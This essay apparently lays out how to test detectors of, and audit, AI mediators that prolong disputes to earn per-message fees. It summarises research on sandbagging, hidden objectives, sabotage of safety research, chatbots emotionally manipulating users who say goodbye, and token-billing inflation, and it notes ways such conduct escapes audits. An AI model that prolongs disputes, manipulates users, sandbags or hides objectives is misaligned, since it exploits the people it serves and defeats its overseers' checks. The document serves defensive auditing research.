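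*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents of AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with their users', has a similar problem. A coding agent that deletes files without being asked may have a goal of its own or may have misunderstood the request. The study instructs its classifier to assume an ordinary error when uncertain. This is fair to the systems under suspicion, but the same rule would label a mediator that subtly prolongs disputes as honest, and a detector that missed the prolongation would be scored as correct.

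### Four groups on the same disputes

Researchers can instead create transcripts and label each one by how they made it. They might write 50 disputes, each with private limits for both sides, and have simulated parties go through each one four times.

| Group | Mediator | Parties | What a flag would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Competent, with no reason to delay | Ordinary | A plain false alarm |
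| Unskilled | Honest but poor at mediating | Ordinary | The detector mistakes incompetence for intent |
| Stalling party | The skilled mediator again | One has orders to stall | The detector blames the mediator for a party's conduct |
| Known prolonger | Instructed or trained to prolong disputes | Ordinary | A correct detection |

The test must include honest but unskilled mediators. If every honest mediator is skilled, the prolongers will stand out by being slow, and a detector that only recognizes incompetence will score perfectly. The unskilled mediators should also waste about as many turns as the prolongers. If prolongers add 12 turns to a dispute and unskilled mediators add four, a detector can succeed by counting turns. A weak model is a better choice for this group than a strong model told to act incompetent, because the strong model would also be pretending, as the prolongers are.

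Investigators can easily mistake incompetence for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify those two. One of the three honest models was a small, weak model that looked larger than it was. The second team expected it to be more capable, grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. A reviewer who expects a well-known company's mediator to be competent could similarly mistake its incompetence for deliberate prolongation.

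The labels need checking too, because a mediator instructed to prolong disputes may not do so. Taylor and colleagues gave each sandbagging model a secret password that switched the sandbagging off, and required the model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it. A mediator instructed to prolong disputes could have a similar switch. Researchers testing the detector would keep that mediator only if its disputes lasted, say, at least six turns longer with the behaviour on.

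### Prolongers made by instruction and by training

The easiest way to create a mediator that prolongs disputes is to tell a model to keep the parties talking. This realistically imitates a mediator whose operator gave that order, but it is a less realistic model of subtler prolongation, because a model acting on an explicit order may overdo it. In a practice round, Taylor and colleagues used simpler models, and one that had learned from explicit instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. The investigators caught one of the two sandbagging models in that round and accused none of the three honest ones, but they did much worse in the main round. A detector tested only on mediators instructed to prolong disputes may therefore seem more accurate than it is.

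Researchers can also train a model further on examples of needlessly long mediations. The result more closely resembles a mediator that learned to prolong disputes because its developer rewarded length. But when *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined eight models after training on 13 datasets that can induce misbehaviour, all the models gave less coherent answers and some also became less capable. A model trained to prolong disputes may likewise be a worse mediator, and a detector might flag it only for that reason. To guard against this, researchers can give the skilled mediator the same amount of extra training on mediations of ordinary length.

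The training method can affect a test's result as much as the behaviour does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, using four combinations of training methods to instil each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged across the investigator's tools, the guesses included the right answer 51.3% of the time for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. Models that learned a behaviour from written descriptions were easier to investigate than those that learned it from examples. A test of prolongation detectors should therefore include prolonging mediators trained by several methods and report the results for each method separately.

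The most realistic method would probably be to reward a model for every message the parties send and let it find its own ways of prolonging disputes, which could include some the researchers had not thought of. This would cost more, and the researchers would still have to confirm that the model was delaying agreements and not just being more talkative.

### A blind trial with fixed access to evidence

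In a blind trial, the reviewers don't know which mediator produced which transcript. The organisers assign transcripts at random and never give a reviewer two versions of the same dispute, because comparing them could reveal the answer. They also write the scoring rules in advance. Reviewers give a probability rather than a yes or no on whether the mediator prolonged the dispute, so the organisers can see how the errors change with the threshold for flagging a transcript. The organisers should choose the final threshold on a separate set of disputes.

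One group of reviewers gets only the joint transcript. A second group also gets the private sessions, and a third gets both and can run replays, including replays with a different fee. No reviewer sees the mediator's instructions, because they would reveal which mediators were told to prolong disputes. All three groups need the same working time so that differences in their results aren't due to longer study.

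Extra evidence helps in some cases and not in others. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified 35.5% of the hidden behaviours using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best additional tool. With summaries of conversations that another program had held with the same model, it identified only 30.9%, partly because it followed leads in the summaries and explored less. Reviewers with access to private sessions might similarly fix on one undisclosed limit and overlook a stalling party. All 56 models had hidden behaviours, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would have wrongly accused a model that had none.

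### What comparable trials found

In an early blind trial reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The result is encouraging, but the trial did not include honest models to test for false alarms.

Taylor and colleagues added such models, and the results were much worse. The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models and one sandbagger, and judged the other sandbagger fit to deploy. They then had 80 more hours and could train the models, which can restore abilities that a sandbagger is withholding. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared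 one honest model, but they also cleared the sandbagger they had flagged earlier, so they ended with two of the five correct. Training sometimes improved honest models too, which made the results hard to interpret. One team and five models are too few to give reliable error rates.

A larger trial is closer to reviewing a mediation, because its auditors had to judge long records of work in which honest and deliberate mistakes can look alike. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher carry out ten experiments honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full log, AI assistance and the means to run further experiments. They knew that half of the records they might receive were sabotaged.

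The human auditors' median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. In a random pair of audits, one of each kind, the sabotaged record has the higher estimate about 59% of the time (an AUROC of 0.59), compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. They pinpointed the method of sabotage in only 17% of their opportunities. The best AI auditors had AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.74, but their lead over the human auditors could be due to luck.

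Shenoy and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the errors, dead ends and questionable choices in honest research. A reviewer of mediations would face the same difficulty, because unskilled mediators also make honest mistakes.

Auditors did far better in a trial where they could test each suspicion directly. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one of three kinds of flaw in each of 24 statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They added eight clean models and had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times by requesting predictions from the model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance, mostly because the problem was real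 but small. A script written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws.

Replays allow similar experiments on a mediator, so they may be more useful than reading more transcripts. But Shenoy and colleagues' auditors could also run experiments, and they still did poorly. Liu and Yang's instructions probably helped by naming the three kinds of problem to look for.

### Error rates when prolongation is rare

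A detector's sensitivity is the share of prolonged disputes it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest disputes it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. In Shenoy and colleagues' trial, flagging every record with an estimate of at least 54% caught 51% of the sabotage and flagged 31% of the honest records. Lowering the threshold to 30% caught 82% of the sabotage and flagged 73% of the honest records.

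A party accused of nothing more than using a slow service may not care about either number, but an operator accused of misconduct will care about the predictive value, which is the share of flagged disputes that the mediator really prolonged. It depends on how common prolongation is:

Predictive value = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of disputes that are prolonged, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate.

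Suppose a detector catches 80% of prolonged disputes and flags 5% of honest ones. If 2% of 1,000 disputes are prolonged, it flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 16 of its 65 flags are correct, a predictive value of about 25%. In a test set where half the disputes are prolonged, 94% of its flags would be correct.

The same problem affects software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One detector had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of other sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 8% of its alerts would be correct. In the earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, which hides how often alerts would be wrong when attacks are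 rare.

The false positive rate also depends on the mix of honestly mediated disputes. Suppose the detector flags 2.5% of those with skilled mediators, 10% of those with a stalling party and 20% of those with unskilled mediators. If these groups make up 80%, 10% and 10% of honestly mediated disputes, the overall rate is 5%. On a service where 40% have unskilled mediators and 10% have a stalling party, the rate rises to about 10% and the predictive value falls to 14%. Researchers who tested only skilled mediators would have reported a predictive value of 40%. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of deliberately difficult ones, so its predictive value was 12% when tested against the ordinary sessions and 4% against the difficult ones.

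A small trial can't measure a low false positive rate precisely. If reviewers flag five of 100 honest transcripts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. With 80% sensitivity and 2% prevalence, the predictive value could then be from about 13% to 43%. Repeating a test on the same cases may not help much. Liu and Yang audited each flawed model three times and got the same answer all three times on whether the planted flaw was there, so they treated the 72 audits as only 24 independent results.

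### Adding a second test

Researchers can raise the predictive value by requiring two tests to agree. How much it rises depends on whether the tests misclassify the same disputes. Suppose the second test also has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% on the same 1,000 disputes.

| Relation between the tests | Prolonged disputes with two flags | Honest disputes with two flags | Predictive value |
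|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Partly shared errors | 14.4 | 14.7 | 49% |
| Identical errors | 16 | 49 | 25% |

In the middle row, the second test flags 5% of all honest disputes but 30% of those the first test flagged. It also flags 90% of the prolonged disputes that the first test caught. The researchers can measure this overlap by running both tests on the same labelled transcripts. Requiring both tests to flag a dispute means missing more prolonged disputes, since two independent tests both flag only 64% of them.

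Coding the markers and replaying the dispute with another mediator would probably produce many of the same errors, because both can mistake a lack of skill for deliberate prolongation. An unskilled mediator may reopen settled points and will also be slower than a competent comparator. The incentive test should add more information, because a lack of skill doesn't depend on the fee. However, it can miss mediators that prolong disputes out of trained habit, so the researchers should report its sensitivity for them separately.

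Markers in the same transcript are usually not independent evidence of prolongation. Suppose each of three markers appears in 60% of prolonged disputes and 20% of honest ones, so finding one triples the odds of prolongation. If the markers were independent, finding all three would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability of prolongation from 2% to 36%. If they always appeared together, finding all three would only triple the odds, and the probability would be 6%. The true probability will usually lie between these figures, because a single fault, such as a poor memory or a mistake in the ledger, can produce several markers.

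### From implanted to unplanned behaviour

A detector that catches mediators built to prolong disputes for a test may miss one that developed the tendency by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. Flaws planted for tests also tend to be large. The only planted flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed in Liu and Yang's trial was the smallest of its kind, and a mediator that adds two turns to every dispute would be harder to catch than one that adds 12.

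But the accidental case could also be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about doing so, while a model without that training might have to work out its plan in its notes, where a reviewer with access could read it.

Abbasi and colleagues trained five software detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another. All five did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, though one of the methods reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection. The detectors had largely learned accidental features of how each collection was made. In the first, for example, the term "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training records and 5% of the attacked ones. Similarly, a detector trained on prolongers built from a single model might learn phrases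 that model uses often instead of signs of prolongation.

A monitor not trained on either collection did much better, reaching an AUROC of 0.93 on the second. It used a language model to judge whether each action served the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues can't show that this check explains the monitor's success, and the company that released the monitor had already evaluated it on that collection. Still, it seems safer to build a detector that checks whether each of the mediator's questions could have changed the terms than one that looks for typical wording.

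Researchers can estimate how well a detector will transfer by developing it on mediators instructed to prolong disputes and testing it on mediators trained to do so, preferably ones that another team built from a different model. If its sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%, researchers should not expect 80% on a real mediator. At 40%, with the other figures unchanged, it would miss 12 of the 20 prolonged disputes, and only 14% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate is easier to check on real cases, because researchers can use disputes from flat-fee services whose mediators had no evident reason to delay.

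Unplanned examples of related misconduct are scarce. Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues that found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research in the deployments it tested. They also cite a 2026 OpenAI report in which GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model had said it intended to withhold help. OpenAI could measure the gap without knowing in advance what withheld effort would look like in a transcript. The incentive test has the same advantage, because it doesn't depend on recognising how the mediator delays.

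## Auditing a mediation service across many disputes

An auditor may be able to show that a service prolongs disputes without being able to prove that it prolonged any particular one. A single long dispute could always have an innocent explanation, such as a stubborn buyer or a lost receipt. But if disputes are assigned to mediators at random, stubborn buyers should be about as common with one mediator as with another over hundreds of disputes.

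Suppose two mediators each handle 400 randomly assigned disputes, all of which settle, and one takes three turns longer on average. If durations have a standard deviation of 15 turns, nobody could notice three extra turns in one dispute, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the averages is about 0.9 to 5.1 turns. The slower mediator may add three turns to every dispute or 12 turns to a quarter of them. The auditor could conclude that it added about 1,200 turns in total without being able to identify any particular dispute that it prolonged.

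Even a detector that raises many false alarms is useful at this scale. If a mediator prolongs 10% of disputes when paid by the message and none on a flat fee, the detector that catches 80% of prolonged disputes and flags 5% of honest ones will flag about 125 of 1,000 disputes under the per-message fee and 50 under the flat fee. More than a third of the 125 flags are wrong, but false alarms should be about equally common under both fees, so they can't explain the gap.

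An auditor can assign disputes at random, plant scripted disputes, or compare existing logs. Random assignment gives the strongest evidence, and existing logs give the weakest.

### Assigning disputes at random

Random assignment needs the operator's cooperation. A computer outside the operator's control randomly assigns each new dispute to one of two mediators, or to one of two fee schemes, before the mediator sends a message. The auditor counts the turns the parties take before settling and keeps every dispute in its assigned group, even if the parties quit or ask for another mediator, so that a mediator can't appear fast by driving parties away.

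Assigning mediators at random shows whether one of them causes longer disputes, though the slower mediator may only be unskilled. Assigning fee schemes at random shows whether disputes take longer when the operator earns money from each message. This applies the behavioural test of deliberate prolongation to a whole service. Unlike a replay, a fee trial involves real parties. It also captures the effects of anything the operator does in response to the fee, such as rewriting the mediator's instructions.

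The main threat to a trial of fee schemes is that parties who pay by the message may hurry. To avoid this, all parties can be charged the same flat price while a sponsor, such as a court, pays the operator by the message in half of the disputes. An operator might also behave well only until the trial ends. Permanently assigning fee schemes at random in a small share of disputes would make this more expensive, because the operator would have to keep behaving well.

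Nobody appears to have run such a trial on an AI mediation service.

### How many disputes a trial needs

Since some disputes never settle, the auditor should compare settlement rates using survival analysis rather than compare the average length of disputes. The hazard ratio is one group's settlement rate per turn divided by the other's. A ratio of 0.8 means that an open dispute with the slower mediator is 20% less likely to settle on any given turn. If both rates stay constant, that mediator's disputes last about 25% longer, for example 30 turns instead of 24.

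Schoenfeld's formula, which medical researchers use to plan trials, gives the number of settled disputes needed in two equal groups combined:

*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *HR*)²

*HR* is the hazard ratio. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a hazard ratio of 0.8, the formula gives 31.4/0.0498, or about 630.

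| Hazard ratio | Extra length, if rates are constant | Settled disputes needed | Total disputes, if half settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 2,830 | 5,660 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 630 | 1,260 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 250 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 65 | 130 |

A large platform could collect 1,260 disputes quickly, but a small one might take years. An operator could keep its delays too small for an audit of ordinary size to detect, since detecting an 11% increase takes more than four times as many disputes as detecting a 25% increase.

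The formula assumes that the disputes are independent. If the auditor assigns whole companies to a fee scheme and each company brings 20 disputes, disputes from the same company will resemble one another. A correlation of 0.05 between them raises the required number of settled disputes by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 1,230. Assigning each dispute separately avoids most of this increase.

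### Planting disputes with scripted parties

An auditor who lacks the operator's cooperation can pose as customers. Two people, or two AI models, follow scripts with private limits that the auditor has chosen, such as $60 for the buyer and $80 for the seller. The scripts also set when each party concedes, for example by accepting any proposal within its limit the second time the mediator makes it. The auditor therefore knows the zone of possible agreement and that neither party is stalling. The auditor can submit the same dispute to several services, or to one service under each of its pricing plans.

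The best model for this design is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study of six popular apps that offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and coded all 1,200 replies for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something the user would miss.

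Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 374 of 1,000 farewells (37%), with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, were manipulative, and including them lowers the overall rate to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but a comparison of six apps that differ in many ways can't establish it.

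A user's farewell is a good point to test for prolongation because it can be compared across conversations, and a chatbot that isn't trying to prolong the chat would say goodbye. A mediation audit could use the point when both parties have privately stated limits that overlap and only one issue is open. The auditor would record whether the mediator's next message moves towards a deal or raises something else.

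The app audit could not show that the manipulative replies kept anyone talking, because the user was a script that ended with the farewell. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,161 people, who each talked to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.60 more after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The other four manipulative replies also led people to send more messages than the neutral goodbye did.

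The random choice made the six groups alike apart from chance, which supports the claim that the replies caused the difference. Strictly, that claim covers only the researchers' chatbot, because nobody varied the replies at random in the commercial apps. The experiment also doesn't show why the apps' chatbots reply as they do.

An auditor would need to measure both how often a mediator does something that could prolong a dispute and how much delay it causes. For example, planted disputes could show that a mediator reopens a settled point in 30% of cases, and an experiment with human parties could show that each reopening adds five turns. Reopening settled points would then add an average of 1.5 turns per dispute.

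The main risk with planted disputes is that the operator will recognise them and handle them honestly. Auditors can base the scripts on real disputes, vary the names and amounts, use ordinary accounts and spread the cases over several months. Before sending any, they can also test whether people can pick out the scripted disputes from a mix of real and scripted ones. Planting disputes may break a service's terms of use, and it wastes a human mediator's time if one takes over, so a private auditor should get legal advice first.

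### Methods from audits of token billing

AI companies usually charge for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word, so a provider earns more if its model writes more. This is probably the closest existing parallel to a mediator paid by the message. Researchers have studied two ways of overcharging: reporting more tokens than the model produced, and making the model produce more than it needs to.

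Prolongation more closely resembles making the model write more, because the customer receives everything on the bill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* that users can't detect this from length alone, since they don't know how long the answer would otherwise have been. Excess duration is hard to estimate for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues send each question twice, once as it is and once with an added request that should lengthen the answer. An ordinary service gives a much longer answer to the second version, but a service that is already stretching its answers has less room to lengthen them, so its answer grows by less. They report an average detection rate of 85.1% in tests on four models, with false positives below 2%. They then audited 15 live services and flagged seven.

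At a false-positive rate of 2%, an audit of 15 honest services would flag fewer than one on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the seven flags. But the live services may differ from the four test models, and Chen and colleagues describe the seven only as consistent with inflation. Their definition of inflation also includes any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so a flag is not evidence of motive.

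An auditor could apply the same idea to a mediator by having the scripted parties ask it to be thorough in half of the planted disputes. If the request adds 12 turns with most mediators but only three with the audited one, that mediator may already be close to its maximum length. Nobody has tested this. It may not work, because Chen and colleagues trace the limit to how likely a model is to end a single answer, whereas a mediator can always start another round.

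Misreported token counts have led to a different tool that may be easier to borrow. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider could bill "Morocco" as three tokens when the model had produced it as one. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test that an auditor can check after every answer. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, and each answer changes it as follows:

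New score = old score × (1 + *λE*)

*E* is the reported number of tokens minus the number the auditor would expect for that text, and *λ* determines how much each answer affects the score. The auditor flags the provider if the score ever passes 20. For an honest provider, the errors cancel out on average, and the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. In experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

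The auditor needs the model's own token probabilities to calculate the expected number, and a mediation has no equivalent. The auditor can instead use pairs of planted disputes, running the same script once on the per-message plan and once on the flat-fee plan. *E* is then the difference in party turns. With a limit of 100 turns per dispute and *λ* set at 0.01, the score can't fall below zero. If the per-message plan adds 12 turns on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 14, the score will typically pass 20 after about 30 pairs. If the plan adds only three turns on average, that takes about 150 pairs.

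An ordinary significance test would produce too many false alarms if the auditor checked it after every pair and stopped at the first significant result. The running score allows for repeated checking, so the auditor can stop planting disputes as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Comparing the logs of past disputes

Existing logs are the easiest evidence to obtain, and they come from real disputes. The auditor takes every dispute from a fixed period, including the abandoned ones, and records what was known before the mediator's first message, such as the amount at stake and the number of issues. A survival regression estimates whether disputes with the same recorded features settle more slowly under one mediator or fee plan than under another.

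The main threat is that the disputes also differ in ways nobody recorded. People who expect a hard fight might choose the per-message plan because it has no limit on length, and their disputes would take longer with any mediator. Comparing durations before and after a price change partly addresses this problem. Suppose average duration falls from 34 turns to 28 when a service switches to flat fees, while it falls from 33 to 31 at a similar service that changed nothing. The difference in differences is four turns. This estimate is reliable only if nothing else changed at the first service, and operators often update their models.

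Logs are even harder to interpret when the auditor wants to know whether a particular kind of message causes delay. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chat logs showed signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled each message with codes such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. The researchers then used each code to predict the logarithm of the number of messages remaining, controlling for the message's position in the conversation. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages.

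Moore and colleagues call this a correlation. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to receive and send them. Adjusting for a message's position doesn't separate these explanations, because if two messages each come halfway through their conversations, the one with more messages after it is in the longer conversation. The regression therefore mostly measures whether romantic messages are more common in long conversations.

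The participants came forward because they had been harmed, so they don't represent chatbot users in general. The labels were also imperfect. In a check of 560 messages, the model found a code in 299, and most of the human raters agreed in only 183 of those. De Freitas and colleagues avoided the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning the reply when the person was already leaving.

A mediator can reopen a point at turn 26 only if the dispute lasts until turn 26, so disputes with reopened points will be longer than average even if reopening causes no delay. To correct for this, an auditor should take disputes that were still open at the same turn with the same issues settled, and compare those in which the mediator then reopened a point with those in which it didn't. This removes the distortion from timing, but it doesn't rule out that the mediator reopened points because it had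 noticed doubts that the ledger doesn't record.

### Confidentiality law and consent

Mediation law protects what people say in a mediation so that they will speak frankly, which makes transcripts harder to obtain than taxi routes or billing records. In the United States, the main model is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Mediation Act* (2001), which states can adopt. It creates a privilege, meaning a right to keep mediation communications out of legal proceedings. According to the drafters' comments published by the Maine Legislature, this privilege applies to evidence and discovery and is not a broader rule of confidentiality. Outside such proceedings, Section 8 makes communications confidential "to the extent agreed by the parties or provided by other law" (quoted in Disputing's *The Uniform Mediation Act and Confidentiality*).

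For a voluntary audit, the contract between the parties and the operator may therefore matter more than the privilege. In court, the privilege in Illinois's version of the Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Uniform Mediation Act* (2014), does not cover communications offered to prove or disprove a complaint of professional misconduct against a mediator. This exception helps a party who has already filed a complaint, but it is less clear that it would give access to records of hundreds of other people's disputes to show a pattern.

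It is also unclear whether the Act applies to AI mediators, because it defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". If software doesn't count as an individual, the parties may lack the privilege they expected, and an operator may be unable to use that privilege to refuse an audit.

In cross-border civil and commercial disputes, Article 7 of the EU's Mediation Directive (2008/52/EC) generally prevents courts and arbitrators from compelling mediators, or people who help administer a mediation, to give evidence about it unless the parties agree. There are exceptions for overriding public policy, such as protecting children, and for disclosure needed to carry out or enforce the settlement. Neither expressly covers complaints about the mediator, and member states can adopt stricter rules. The article doesn't stop parties from agreeing to an audit.

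Both sides have to consent, because each transcript contains messages from both. If 70% of people agree and the two sides decide independently, only 49% of disputes will be available. The operator should ask before the mediation begins, since people who ask to see the record afterwards are likely to be unhappy. Even then, the disputes with consent may differ from the rest. The auditor can check for this by comparing the number of turns in the two groups, without reading the transcripts.

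The stronger designs need less private material. A randomised trial can be done with only turn counts, outcomes and fee schemes, and a planted dispute exposes no real person's material because the auditor controls both parties. Only a study of the mediator's moves in real disputes needs the transcripts.

### Operators who control the logs

An operator under suspicion usually holds the only full set of records. It could leave out its longest disputes, or supply instructions written after the audit began. Audits of token billing have the same problem. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit based on a provider's own reports can only check whether those reports are consistent with one another.

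One remedy is to collect evidence that the operator can't change. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a billing system in which providers issue signed receipts and a separate set of records can reveal calls missing from the bill. With signed receipts, the system ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed, so an operator could hardly refuse something similar for being too slow.

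Each party's app could send the auditor a numbered receipt for every message, including those in private sessions, so that a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing message. Numbering disputes as they arrive would reveal missing disputes in the same way. The operator could also deposit a dated copy of the mediator's instructions with a third party whenever it changes them. These measures would not show that the operator had handed over the mediator's real working notes, because the parties never see those notes.

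Regulators may be able to demand a mediation service's source code. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a provision of the EU's AI Act that gives authorities this access for high-risk systems when other checks have proved insufficient. The provision would apply to a particular mediator only if that mediator counts as high-risk.

### What judging mediators by length would reward

Once a court or platform penalises long disputes, operators will shorten them, and some ways of doing so are worse than delay. A mediator could press the weaker party to settle, leave out awkward issues, or turn away difficult cases. It could also combine six questions in one long message, which reduces the number of turns without saving time.

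A shorter mediation may not save turns if the agreement fails. Suppose one mediator settles disputes in 20 turns, but 20% of its agreements collapse and each of those disputes takes another 30 turns. It then averages 26 turns per dispute. A mediator that takes 24 turns and has 5% of its agreements collapse averages 25.5. An audit should therefore record whether the parties did what they promised, for example whether the refund arrived and both reviews came down, and whether the dispute came back within a few months.

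Fairness is easiest to measure in planted disputes, because the auditor knows the smallest refund the buyer will accept and the largest the seller will pay. If those limits are $60 and $80, and the average refund falls from $70 to $63 after a service starts rewarding speed, the shorter disputes are coming at the buyers' expense. In real disputes, the auditor can ask both parties whether the terms were fair and whether they felt free to refuse. The survey has to include people who walked away, since they may have been under the most pressure.

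General satisfaction is worth measuring but may miss manipulation. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people each read one of the chatbot's replies to a farewell. Those who read the "one more thing" reply rated it as more manipulative than others rated a neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app or to criticise it. A mediator might similarly prolong or rush a dispute without lowering its overall rating. Specific questions, such as whether the mediator kept returning to matters already agreed, are more likely to reveal the problem.

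A regulator could also penalise only the extra length that appears when the operator earns more from longer disputes. A careful mediator that takes 30 turns whatever the fee arrangement would then have no reason to hurry. But an operator could easily defeat this rule by slowing its flat-fee disputes to match. To catch this, the auditor would also have to compare the flat-fee disputes with those of other services, which would again put some pressure on a slow but honest mediator to be quick.
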